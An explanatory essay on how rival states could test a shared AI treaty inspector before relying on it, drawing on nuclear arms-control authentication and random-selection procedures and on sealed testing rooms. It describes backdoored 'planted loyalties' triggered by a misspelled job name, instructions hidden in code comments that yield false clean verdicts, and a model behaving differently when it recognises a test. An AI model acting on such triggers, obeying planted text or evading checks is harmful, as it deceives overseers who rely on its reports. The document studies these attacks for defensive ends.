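# How rivals could each test an AI inspector before agreeing to use it

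## The AI inspector and what each rival needs to check

An AI inspector is an AI system that reads a party's private records and reports only whether that party has broken agreed rules. Researchers have proposed such inspectors for agreements between states that distrust each other, chiefly agreements to limit AI development. The main attraction is confidentiality, since a human inspector would remember a rival's files after leaving. Software can read the same files inside a guarded building and give a one-word answer, after which the guards can wipe the machine.

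Each state's security would depend on software that its rival helped to build. Each would therefore want to run an acceptance test, which is the set of tests a party runs on a proposed inspector before agreeing to abide by its reports. The tester is the rival that runs these tests, or the team that runs them for it.

Suppose two countries, A and B, agree not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation or on data about making pathogens more dangerous. Each keeps private records of its training, including code, datasets, and logs of which chips ran which job. One AI inspector will read both countries' records. A company in A supplied the inspector's underlying model, and engineers from both countries then trained it further for the task.

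That model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training that determine its behaviour. A large model has many billions of them, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. An engineer can read a short program and say what it will do in a given case, but nobody can do this with a model's weights, which is much of why an inspector is hard to test.

### How one inspector works

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes in detail a system for checking claims about someone's private files, such as whether a company's code really implements the method in a published paper. The paper is not about treaties. In its design, software on the owner's side holds the files, and software on the questioner's side uses a language model to break a broad question into narrow ones. An auditor, also a language model, reads the files and answers each narrow question with True, False, Unsure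 or Error.

1. The owner signs a ticket that caps the session, for example at 40 questions and 50 file requests per question.
2. The owner starts the auditor inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. The processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and both sides can compare this with the published source code.
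3. The owner computes a fingerprint of every file and sends the auditor a signed list.
4. The questioner sends a question, and the auditor lists, searches and opens files to answer it. If a file does not match its fingerprint, the session stops.
5. A fixed filter lets only the four permitted words through. The auditor's reasoning goes into a log that only the owner can decrypt.

The list of fingerprints is a commitment, which means it fixes the content of the files without revealing it. A hash function makes each fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string. Changing one character of the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. If the content is short enough to guess, the owner mixes in random characters first. If A hands over the fingerprint of a training log in March, A cannot substitute a cleaner log in June.

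However, a log that was false in March is still false. To address this, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a fingerprinting system that the owner does not control in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the original data behind any hash, to be checked in a private facility.

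In Rowstron's design, the cap on questions limits leaks. One answer out of four carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 answers carry at most 80 bits. That is about ten characters of plain text, too little for a 256-bit encryption key and far too little for a model's weights. But this bound applies to a single session. A questioner who could force any of the four answers would have the whole key after four sessions, so A and B would need a cap over the life of their agreement. The bound also excludes information leaked through how long each answer takes. Rowstron suggests sending every reply after the same fixed time, such as 20 minutes, but did not build this.

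Rowstron tried the system on 21 public codebases from computer science papers, treating the code as private. Asked whether the code implemented its own paper, the system answered yes for 18 of them, and Rowstron's inspection supported the three exceptions. Given a paper from the wrong project, it answered no every time, which is a good result on an easy test. Three further questions concerned only the code: whether it was complete, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. The paper supplied should not have affected these answers, but 18 of the 63 changed when the paper did. Rowstron attributes the changes to borderline cases. In one project, the system reported insecure home-made cryptography, but a second AI tool with full access to the code found none. The second tool agreed with most of the system's other answers, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because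 both ran on the same Gemini model.

Two shortcuts in the experiment would be unacceptable to rivals. Rowstron emulated the trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor, and the language model ran remotely, so the contents of the files went to an outside company. The design could instead use a smaller, somewhat less capable model that runs entirely inside the protected hardware.

The owner of the files can attack the auditor too. A comment in the code telling it to ignore errors may produce a false clean result, and Rowstron accepts that no filter can keep such text out and still let the auditor read the real files. As a defence, both sides sign a running fingerprint of every exchange, which leaves lasting evidence of the planted text. This should deter a company that fears a lawsuit. If A cheated in this way, though, the detailed record would be in A's archive, under A's key, and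 B could see it only if the agreement obliged A to open it and A complied.

### Proposals for agreements between states

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sketches an "evaluations bot", an AI inspector that two countries would design together and then use to examine each other's AI models in a data centre both trust. Scher and Thiergart suggest a bot because a serious evaluation requires direct access to a model's weights, repeated experiments and further training, and a state would hesitate to give a foreign government's staff that much access. In November 2024 they estimated that AI systems able to do such confidential work were one to four years away, and warned that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy.

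They say little about hidden behaviour. They claim that, given the joint design process, "both countries could have faith that the model is not backdoored", but they describe no test that would justify this faith. Elsewhere they discuss a state training its own models to drop their rules when a certain password appears. Joint design would not rule out the same trick in an inspector, because A's company would bring a model it had already trained, and B's engineers could watch only the work done after that.

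Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, leave open who or what would do the inspecting. Their proposed hardware would keep a country's models, data and code confidential while fixed programs, or perhaps humans or AI agents working step by step, tested them. They think human testers would make confidentiality harder to maintain. They leave largely to future work the question of how a state would satisfy itself about the AI agent, and they say that many of the technologies they survey still need to be built or stress-tested.

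*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a more specific role for AI. Cankaya would use "inspector agents" to judge what somebody used a model for, because that takes interpretation, whereas a simple comparison can show whether the model is on an approved list. In an early demonstration by Hausenloy and Li, Anthropic's model Claude read measurements such as power draw, memory use and temperature, then judged whether chips were training a model or running one, and how large the model was. Cankaya's list of open problems includes resistance to deliberate deception, false alarms, instructions hidden in the files, and backdoors, which make up most of what an acceptance test would look for.

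Cankaya also rejects the trusted execution environment for this purpose, because rival states are unlikely to believe that a commercial chipmaker can resist pressure from a foreign government or its own. The alternative is at least three separate groups of computers: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one that a third party trusts. All of them run the same check, and no result is released unless their answers match. This would catch a doctored machine but not a doctored model, because if all three groups load the same weights, a backdoor produces the same wrong answer in each.

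### Authentication and certification

Nuclear arms control has dealt with a simpler version of the problem. A radiation detector could confirm that a closed container holds a warhead, but the full reading might also reveal secrets of the warhead's design to the inspector. The usual solution is an information barrier, a combination of equipment and procedures that takes the full measurement and releases only the agreed result.

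*Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) separates two checks on such equipment. Through authentication, the inspecting side establishes that the equipment reports the truth, meaning that it works as specified and nobody has altered it in a way that falsifies the result. Through certification, the inspected side establishes that the equipment does not leak that side's secrets, even indirectly. In Tolk's example, a detector that finishes counting early would suggest a stronger radioactive source even if the display showed only the permitted answer.

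During a visit to a warhead store, one state inspects and the other hosts. When an AI inspector reads both countries' records, A and B are each inspector and host at the same time.

| | Inspector reads A's records | Inspector reads B's records |
|---|---|---|
| What A needs | Certification: A's secrets stay inside | Authentication: B's breaches come out |
| What B needs | Authentication: A's breaches come out | Certification: B's secrets stay inside |

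These needs conflict. B wants to see the reasoning behind every verdict on A, because reasoning exposes mistakes, but A wants none of it to leave the building. A also needs to know that the inspector will not accuse it falsely, a concern that Tolk's definition of certification does not cover. A therefore has to check the inspector's accuracy on A's own records as well as on B's.

Tolk asks that the equipment be simple and its source code open to inspection. A language model meets these requirements poorly. A and B can confirm, number by number, that the installed weights match an agreed copy, but this doesn't show them what the model does.

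### Four failures

A flaw is any behaviour of the inspector that breaks the written acceptance criteria. The flaws that matter to A and B fall into four categories.

A missed violation is a breach of the rules that the inspector does not report. Say B wants to train a model above the computation ceiling. It splits the run into five jobs under different project names and passes the weights from each job to the next. Every job is below the ceiling on its own, and the inspector treats them as five separate models, so it reports nothing.

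A false alarm is a report of a breach where none occurred. For example, a power cut might stop a lawful training run in A, and the engineers might restart it from the last saved copy. The log then contains two overlapping stretches of work. The inspector counts the full planned total for each attempt and reports that A has gone over the ceiling. To clear itself, A may have to show B the records it wanted to protect. Cankaya warns that an agreement will collapse quickly if the parties treat every technical error as deliberate cheating. Routinely excusing errors is also dangerous, because a cheat can pass off a breach as an error.

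The inspector can leak information even when every verdict is correct. Suppose B notices that the inspector answers Unsure whenever a question involves one part of A's training code. B works out from this pattern that A is using an unfamiliar training method there, which the agreement did not entitle B to know.

The last is a planted loyalty, which is hidden behaviour that whoever made or altered the model built in to favour one party. A's company might have trained the underlying model to pass any job whose name contains a particular misspelling. B tests the inspector on thousands of forged records, none with that misspelling, and it catches every breach. Once the agreement is in force, A's engineers misspell the names of the jobs they want to hide. B could plant a loyalty too, because its engineers took part in the later training. Tolk calls the equivalent in nuclear equipment a "hidden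 switch", a feature that lets an adversary make the device work correctly in tests and give altered results in use, and says that performance testing will not detect it. Adding test cases helps against ordinary mistakes, but much less against a trigger that somebody chose because no tester would think of it.

Looking for such flaws requires red-teaming, which means attacking a system as an adversary would, to find its weaknesses before a real adversary does. B's team would hide breaches in forged logs, hide instructions in code comments and try to make the inspector reveal more than it should. Rowstron's system had undergone little red-teaming. In one trial, Rowstron had the system examine its own source code and asked whether anyone had made a good attempt to extract information from it. The system found an attempt, which it rated as low quality.

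Red-teaming also poses a problem between rivals, because a tester who finds a way to fool the inspector has found a way to cheat. Cankaya points out that a state can rehearse attacks in secret on replicas of a verification system and use only those that work reliably.

### Why each rival would want its own test

Past practice between pairs of states suggests that each country would test the AI inspector itself, although a neutral body could run one test for both. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analysed 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Two-party treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while treaties with many parties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile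 factory for thirteen years, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, the United States and China would likewise each run an independent verification effort, alongside a common agency.

The treaty figures cover who inspected, not who tested the equipment, so they do not prove that a neutral tester would fail. A better reason for each rival to run its own tests is that the most useful attacks are secret. B's intelligence services may know a way to hide a trigger in a model. They would not share it with an international staff that A might have penetrated, so the neutral test would omit the attack B fears most. B, which was unwilling to take the inspector on trust, would also have to trust the neutral body's report. According to Baker and colleagues, even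 the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue for neutral inspectors in treaties with many members, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Coordination is no obstacle for two countries, but accusations of political motive are still a problem, because A can call any flaw that B reports a pretext. This is a good reason to add a neutral test to the rivals' own two tests, but not much reason for either rival to give up its own.

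There is no public record of rival states running acceptance tests on an AI inspector. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the nearest precedent, a trial in which the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic used software from the privacy group OpenMined. The institute's biology questions and Anthropic's model went into a secure enclave, which kept the questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute. The evaluation took under two hours. It was a rehearsal using public questions and GPT-2, a model anyone can download. The trial showed that a government body and a company can agree on joint control of a test and enforce it, but it showed this only for a case where nothing secret was at stake and both parties wanted the test to succeed. It also differed from a test of an AI inspector because the model was only being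 evaluated, and nobody was proposing to accept its verdicts.

Rivals would also need a place to run the inspector. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying compliance with rules on AI in data centres could be possible within a few years, with serious effort. One scheme it outlines requires a data centre that both sides have verified and that can process private data without exposing it. The states would have to build this data centre first.

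## Setting up the test: fixing the model, drawing copies and sealing the room

B learns something useful from an acceptance test only if the inspector it attacked is the one that later reads A's records. After the test, A could swap the model, edit its instructions or install it on a machine that changes its answers. Designers of nuclear inspection equipment have worked on a similar problem for about three decades, and one of their procedures can be adapted for an AI inspector.

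### Six steps from design to use

MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, proposed a procedure for a radiation detector that a host country would let a rival use on its warheads (*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, 2012). The middle column below lists their six steps, and the right-hand column shows them adapted to the inspector that A and B want to share.

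| Step | Radiation detector | AI inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Joint development | Both countries design it and keep identical reference copies | Both countries finish the model, write the acceptance criteria and commit to the whole package |
| 2. Host certification | The host examines several copies in private | The host examines several machines that could run the model |
| 3. Random selection | The inspecting side picks one copy for use and at least one to take home; the rest go into storage under both countries' seals | The same, for the machines |
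| 4. Private examination | The inspecting side takes its copies apart at home | The inspecting side takes machines apart at home, and attacks the model there or in a sealed testing room |
| 5. Joint functional test | Both countries test the chosen copy at the host's site | Both countries check the fingerprints and run cases with known answers |
| 6. Use | The detector measures the host's warheads | The inspector reads the host's records |

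The order of the steps settles a dispute over who handles the equipment last. The host fears that the inspecting side could add a hidden transmitter after the host's check, while the inspecting side fears that the host could add a switch that makes a fake warhead pass. MacArthur and colleagues therefore expect each side to insist on the last private inspection, which is impossible with a single machine.

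Random selection gives each side most of what it wants. The host is the last to inspect privately the machine that goes into use. The inspecting side never opens that machine, but it opens others from the same batch, and the host must finish any tampering before it knows which ones. The inspecting side can select the machines alone, by any method the host cannot predict. The host has already certified every machine, so it loses nothing whichever its rival picks.

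A and B inspect each other, so they need two draws. A certifies the machines in its own data centre and B draws from them, and they swap roles in B's data centre.

Custody is the weak point after B chooses a machine, because the machine stays in A's building until the inspection. MacArthur and colleagues rely on enclosures that reveal tampering. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) adds cameras, so that a host would have to defeat the seal and the camera at once. MacArthur and colleagues concede that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that how to do it in practice is poorly understood. They also assume that both countries want the agreement to succeed, which A and B can't count on.

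One of their design rules forbids "black boxes", meaning any component that one side does not fully understand. An AI inspector's weights break this rule for both sides, and none of the later steps fixes this. Every copy of the inspector contains the same weights, so a random draw cannot expose a planted loyalty. The draw protects B only against tampering with individual machines. To find a planted loyalty, B has to attack the model and then make sure that A installs the same model.

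The joint functional test, however, is easier with an AI inspector. A realistic test of a warhead detector needs kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which the host owns. MacArthur and colleagues found it hard to imagine how anyone could put a sample in the detector without the host knowing which sample it was. An AI inspector's test records are files, so B can prepare thousands of them, encrypt them, and choose the next one at random while A watches.

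### The odds of beating the draw

Suppose A certifies ten machines to run the inspector. B draws one for use and two for teardown, which means taking them apart completely. A wants the machine in use to hide its breaches, so it secretly alters some of the ten before the draw. A succeeds only if the machine in use is an altered one and both of the torn-down machines are clean. If A alters k machines, the chance of this is

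P(k) = (k/10) × ((10 − k)/9) × ((9 − k)/8)

The first fraction is the chance that B picks an altered machine for use. The second and third are the chances that the first and second teardown machines are clean, given what B has already drawn.

| Machines altered | A succeeds | B finds an altered machine | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 37.8% | 46.7% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 53.3% | 29.2% |
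| 4 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 13.9% | 77.8% | 8.3% |

If A does not mind being caught, its best choice is to alter three machines. This gives A a 17.5% chance of success, though B will find an altered machine more than half the time. A 17.5% chance is uncomfortably high for B if the stakes are a secret training run. A more cautious cheat would alter one machine and be twice as likely to be caught as to succeed.

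No other choice gives A better odds than that. If exactly one of the three machines that B draws is altered, it is twice as likely to be torn down as to be used. If B draws more than one altered machine, A cannot succeed. So with two teardowns, cheating is worthwhile only if A would gain more than twice as much from success as it would lose from exposure. With five teardowns, A would have to gain more than five times as much. This holds for any number of machines in the batch. But it assumes that A would lose something if exposed, and A might say that the odd component B found was a manufacturing fault.

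Extra teardowns do less to reduce A's chance of success. If A alters one machine out of ten, there is a 10% chance that B picks it for use, even if B tears down the other nine. To get below that, B needs a bigger batch. With twenty machines and nine teardowns, A's best chance falls to about 5.3%, but the two countries have to pay for twenty machines and destroy nine. Altered machines may still be among the spares, so when a spare replaces a broken machine, B should draw it at random and tear down another. Kouzes and colleagues likewise want the inspecting side to authenticate a system again after any repair.

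All of these figures hold only if a teardown always reveals an alteration, which is doubtful for modern chips. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing the trace elements mixed into its silicon, without adding parts or changing the layout. The change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. If each teardown has a 50% chance of detecting an altered machine, A's best choice is to alter six, and its chance of success rises to 30.8%. If teardowns find nothing, A alters all ten and always succeeds.

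People who authenticate treaty equipment don't claim to take it apart completely. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, expected the processor to be the hardest part to verify, and the AI chips that would run an inspector are among the most complex processors. Warner, Tanner and colleagues (2017), in *Authentication and Certification Approach*, tried out a checklist on a fairly simple handheld radiation detector, starting with non-destructive tests and leaving more intrusive ones for possible later work. According to Kouzes and colleagues, the cost of authentication rises faster than confidence in the equipment, and no amount of money brings that confidence to 100%.

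The parties still need a draw even if they buy the machines from a neutral manufacturer. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* treats equipment as the host's if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, whoever made it. For commercial software, Kouzes and colleagues suggest a "blind buy" of a product with a large market, so that nobody knows in advance which copy will be used for a treaty. B could buy some of the machines in the same way, but the protection would end as soon as A was alone with them in a warehouse.

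### Fixing the model and everything around it

Weights are much easier to check than machines. Brotz describes two ways to compare a piece of equipment with a trusted reference. An exact comparison checks every bit, usually through a fingerprint, and fails if any bit differs. A functional comparison tests whether two different things do the same job, such as whether a compiled program does what its source code describes, and it tends to leave some doubt. Weights allow an exact comparison. Both countries sign a commitment to the file before the tests begin. When A installs the inspector, B computes the fingerprint of the installed file. If it matches the commitment, no weight has changed.

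B should compute that fingerprint on its own device, reading directly from the storage, because a doctored machine could report the right fingerprint and then load something else.

The weights are only part of what decides a verdict, so the commitment has to cover the whole package:

- **The weights in the form in which they will run.** Engineers often round weights to fewer digits to save memory. The rounded model is a different model, and a test of the original does not automatically apply to it.
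- **The instructions.** These include the agreed rules and anything else the model reads besides the records. Rowstron's trial showed that such extra reading can change a verdict it should not affect.
- **The tools.** These are the programs that list, search and open files, the filter on the output, and the caps on questions.
- **The software underneath.** This means the libraries that do the arithmetic and the compilers that built them. Kouzes and colleagues ask that evaluators use the same compilers that produced the running program.
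- **The settings.** Examples are how much randomness the model uses in choosing words, and how its work is split between chips.

A fingerprint for each item, plus one for the whole list, lets both countries see which part has changed if a fingerprint no longer matches. If the engineers repair a flaw, the repaired package has a new fingerprint and the old test no longer covers it.

Settings matter because of rounding. A computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, gives this as one reason why a model's output is hard to reproduce exactly. The difference is tiny, but in a borderline case it could change a True to an Unsure, and B would be unable to tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the change.

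Cankaya argues that the operator can make the output exactly repeatable by recording five things: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips shared the work, the software versions, and how many requests the machine processed together at each step. Only the last changes while the model is running. With this record, someone else can reproduce the arithmetic, even on a different type of chip. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the program is not yet efficient.

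If this works at full size, B can check the inspector during use as well as at installation. B picks some of the inspector's answers at random, and a computer that B trusts recalculates them from the same records. An exact match is strong evidence that the tested package produced the answer. If A had substituted another model for one answer in a hundred, and each substitution changed the output, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. B's computer has to read A's records, so it must stay in a sealed room in A's data centre.

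A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could one day replace the recalculation. A's machine would prove that the committed weights produced the answer, and B would never handle the records. But the method is slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over about 2,000 tokens, or pieces of text. An inspector reads far more than that for each question, so proofs at this speed would suit occasional samples. Researchers at the May 2026 workshop reported that the speed gap had narrowed over the previous two years. They also discussed trusted execution environments as a shortcut, but these give limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip, which A would have.

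### The sealed testing room

If A lets B take home a copy of the inspector, B can attack the copy in its own laboratory without A learning anything about the attacks. Kouzes et al. and MacArthur et al. both prefer this arrangement for nuclear equipment. But A's company may refuse to hand over the inspector's weights. The two countries would then need a sealed testing room, an isolated site where they run the tests and from which only agreed results can leave.

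Cankaya has designed a room of this kind for a different job, checking a country's records during an agreement. The room, which nobody has built, has no network connection. Requests come in through a one-way optical link, which has a laser at one end and a receiver that can't send light back at the other. Glass splitters copy each request to Cankaya's three separately trusted groups of computers. The splitters contain no electronics, so both countries can inspect them under a microscope. If the three answers match, the result passes through a device that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, then sends it on in batches or at random times. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing.

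Few companies make AI chips, so B may have to run its share of the work on chips it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes controlling them with a small, simple computer of B's own. This computer sends the chips their inputs and compares their outputs with the expected answers itself. It never sends the chips those answers, so a doctored chip cannot simply copy them.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a warhead detector with a different division of work. The host supplies the hardware that handles secret measurements, and the inspecting side supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own module for reading the result. For an AI inspector, this would let A rule out a hidden transmitter and let B choose the software. B would still rely on chips that A could have altered,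 so it would want a random draw as well.

An acceptance test poses a problem that Cankaya's room does not, because the tester also brings secrets. B's forged records and suspected trigger phrases show what B is looking for, and therefore what it is not looking for. The room has to protect both B's secrets and A's model, and one is much harder to protect than the other.

A model with 100 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 800 billion bits. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep hidden leaks below some thousands of bits per second, but far harder to stop them altogether. At 1,000 bits per second, B would need about 25 years to get the weights out, but a phrase of a few words from B's test inputs would leak in under a second, so limits that protect A's model give almost no protection to those inputs.

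A's computers are the obvious route for such a leak. If the splitters copy every input to all three groups, A's machines receive every attack that B tries, so A cannot be allowed to take them home with their memory intact. Cankaya describes a way to wipe a computer and prove it: fill all of its memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of that data within a time limit. A computer that had kept something would not have room for all of the random data. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping the disks would take hours. Experiments with this method have only just begun, and for a single test the two countries could more simply destroy the disks together.

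A's machines could also reveal B's test methods by failing. Say A builds its computer to return a wrong answer whenever a test contains instructions hidden in code comments. The three answers then disagree, so no result is released. A, waiting outside, notices the missing result and learns one of B's methods. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on how many such faults they will tolerate before they investigate. B can reduce the damage by releasing nothing until all the tests are over, so that A sees a single result and cannot match a failure to a particular attack.

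B's team will need to see how each attack went to improve the next one, so the simplest arrangement is for them to work inside the room. They bring their own screens and search the walls for A's cameras, and A's guards check that nobody carries out a storage device. The testers will remember what they learned, but they can't memorise 100 billion numbers. A cap on the written results also stops B from taking out enough of the inspector's answers to train an imitation.

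The United States and the Soviet Union accepted comparable conditions for measuring each other's nuclear explosions. A protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), in force since 1990, allowed each country to bring its own instruments to seismic stations on the other's territory. The visitors could lock the rooms with their own seals and install equipment to detect tampering. On arrival, they had to give the host the program needed to read any digital recordings, and before leaving, a copy of everything they had recorded. The protocol is good evidence that rivals will tolerate each other's sealed equipment on their own territory. However, its rule on copies suits a measurement in which the host mainly worries that the visitors will record too much. If B had to leave A a full record of its acceptance test, it would reveal its methods.

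### What happened when people tried it

Several parts of this procedure have precedents outside AI.

In June 2022, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership of Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States completed a Data Authentication Demonstration at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. In the imagined disarmament inspection, the equipment came from the inspecting side, so the plant had to certify a device it had not supplied. One of the United States' three partners provided the device, a wired monitor for tracking the custody of stored items. The partners then studied how the plant's certification procedures affected the inspectors' trust in the hardware, software and data. This is the argument over the last private look again, with the roles reversed. Once the host has examined the inspectors' device, the inspectors have to decide whether they can still trust it.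 The exercise took place in a real weapons plant under representative restrictions, a more realistic setting than most proposals can offer. But A and B would lack two advantages the partners had, since the four countries are friends and Sandia, an American laboratory, had designed the monitor.

*Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Hymel and colleagues, describes a related trial at a working nuclear fuel factory. The device copies the operator's own measurements, secures the copy cryptographically and sends it to the inspectors. A and B would need something close to this for any data that both have to see, though in that trial neither side was trying to defeat the other's equipment.

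The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members, including rivals such as the United States and Russia, to fly observation aircraft over each other's territory. The countries being observed wanted to be sure that the cameras could not see too much. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017), the sensors could show detail no finer than 30 centimetres. The treaty annexes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances* required each country to give the others technical data on every sensor, such as the focal length and resolving power of each lens. Every member could then join the certification, where teams examined the aircraft and its sensors on the ground and in flight. According to the treaty text quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Certification Report Clause in Contracts*, the participating countries then examined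 the sensor data together, including data from calibration targets, and wrote a joint report.

The system could accommodate new technology. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation records that a Russian An-30 aircraft was certified for digital sensors in 2014, while most members were still moving away from film. The equipment also didn't always have to come from the same side. The definitions in the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *Open Skies Treaty* provide for flights on which the observed country supplied the aircraft and the observing country sent a representative on board.

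Open Skies is the best evidence that rivals can make joint acceptance of sensitive equipment routine, but a camera is easier to test than an AI inspector. Photographing a marked target on the ground shows whether a camera can resolve 30 centimetres. No comparable test exists for an AI inspector's loyalty. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, whereas a film camera works the same way on a calibration flight as on a real one. And because every country watched the same Open Skies examination, none could try an attack it wanted to keep secret. A and B could jointly certify the fingerprints and the machines, but they would have to attack the model separately.

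The most instructive case for software is the centre in Banbury, England, that examines products made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, for use in British networks. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei owns the centre, but its staff, 39 people at the end of 2020, need the same British security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They do their most sensitive work only in secure premises. Auditors check each year that the centre operates independently of Huawei.

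Huawei gave the centre its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, but British networks run the machine code that a compiler produces from that text. Reviewers who find no problems in the source code learn little about a network unless they can show that the source code corresponds to the machine code it runs. Ideally, the build is repeatable, meaning that the centre can compile the source code itself and get the same machine code that Huawei shipped.

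This took years. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* quoted an earlier report from the centre that described a failure to reproduce builds. The centre and Huawei had made builds repeatable for one of the four products under study. Dark Reading's *UK Watchdog Criticizes Huawei for Lax Software Security, Development* (2019) reported that the board's next findings included an unmanageable build process. In 2020, the centre's tenth year, Huawei supplied eight product builds that the reviewers could link to the source code in the way Britain's cybersecurity agency expected. It promised that from that December it would do the same for all official releases of network products sold in Britain.

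None of this shows that Huawei was hiding anything. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, regarded the security problems the centre found as typical of the whole industry. This is a problem for A and B, because a tester can't tell whether a disorderly build is careless or deliberate.

The centre also depended on Huawei for the things it tested. In 2020, the hardware for six of its nine requests arrived late. The HCSEC Oversight Board accepted that the delays had not harmed the work, but it was more critical of a contractual matter that had in practice limited the British agency's choice of which products the centre examined. An agreement between A and B should therefore fix delivery dates and let the tester choose what to test. As a customer, Britain could also stop buying, a power that neither A nor B would have to the same degree. In July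 2020, after new American trade restrictions on Huawei, the agency advised operators to stop buying certain products because it feared the restrictions would make some of them too hard to assess.

A and B would avoid the worst of the build problem for the weights, since testers can attack the exact file that will run. They would still face all of it for the software around the model, including the tools, the output filter and the libraries that do the arithmetic. A few altered lines in the filter could replace every report of a breach with a clean one. A and B should require repeatable builds during joint development, when either country can still refuse a component that does not have one.

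## Choosing access: queries, internals, training data and the right to retrain

A sealed room and a matching fingerprint establish which inspector B tests, but not what B's team may do with it. The team might be allowed only to send the inspector records and read its verdicts, or also to read its weights, study the data A's company used to train it, or train copies further to see what changes.

AI companies that admit outside testers often let them only query the model, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) even this access is at the developer's discretion. B can't rely on such access, because A could withdraw it as soon as the tests began to find something. The agreement therefore has to specify B's access, and it should do so by listing permitted actions, because the usual labels are ambiguous. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues,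 2024) counts retraining as part of white-box access, which lets a tester see everything inside a model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts retraining a level lower, in "grey-box" access, along with partial views of the internals.

### Queries

With query access, the tester sends inputs and sees outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit needs at least this much. Outputs are evidence about the finished model itself, whereas the same training data or method could have produced many different models. Queries also work the same way whatever is inside the model, so B can write most of its tests before the model arrives and rerun them after a repair.

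Queries are well suited to testing for three of the four failures. B can test for missed violations by forging records of a training run split into five pieces that together exceed the ceiling, then checking whether the inspector reports it. Each country can test for false alarms by feeding in its own lawful records, including the power cuts and restarts. A tester can check for leaks by preparing pairs of lawful records that differ only in a secret, such as the training method. If the answers or their timing differ consistently within the pairs, the inspector is leaking the secret.

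Queries are much weaker at detecting planted loyalties. There are far too many possible inputs to sample thoroughly, and as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

Query access exposes less of A's property than any other kind of access, since B never sees the weights. But some forms of it are much more useful than others. An ordinary chat window lets a person write only the user's messages, while the model itself continues one long text in which markers show who is speaking. A tester who controls the whole text can write the opening words of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or give it a bare fragment to continue. If A agreed to give B "queries" and provided only a chat window, B could not use the techniques that have worked best in experiments.

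### Weights and internal activity

White-box access adds the model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. Testers can read this activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise one pattern, such as the pattern that accompanies false statements. They can also steer the model by adding a pattern to the activity, for example one associated with honesty, and see how the answers change. A sparse autoencoder breaks the activity down into features that a person can label. With the weights, testers can also calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which makes it much faster to find inputs that fool the model.

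Casper and colleagues also argue that internals can provide evidence that a fault is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If a classifier could not tell from the internal activity whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to be adapting. B could likewise check whether a classifier can tell from the inspector's internal activity whose records it is reading. It almost certainly could, if only because engineers in the two countries write their comments in different languages, but this would not show that the inspector favours the records' owner. If the classifier could not tell, that might only mean it was a poor classifier.

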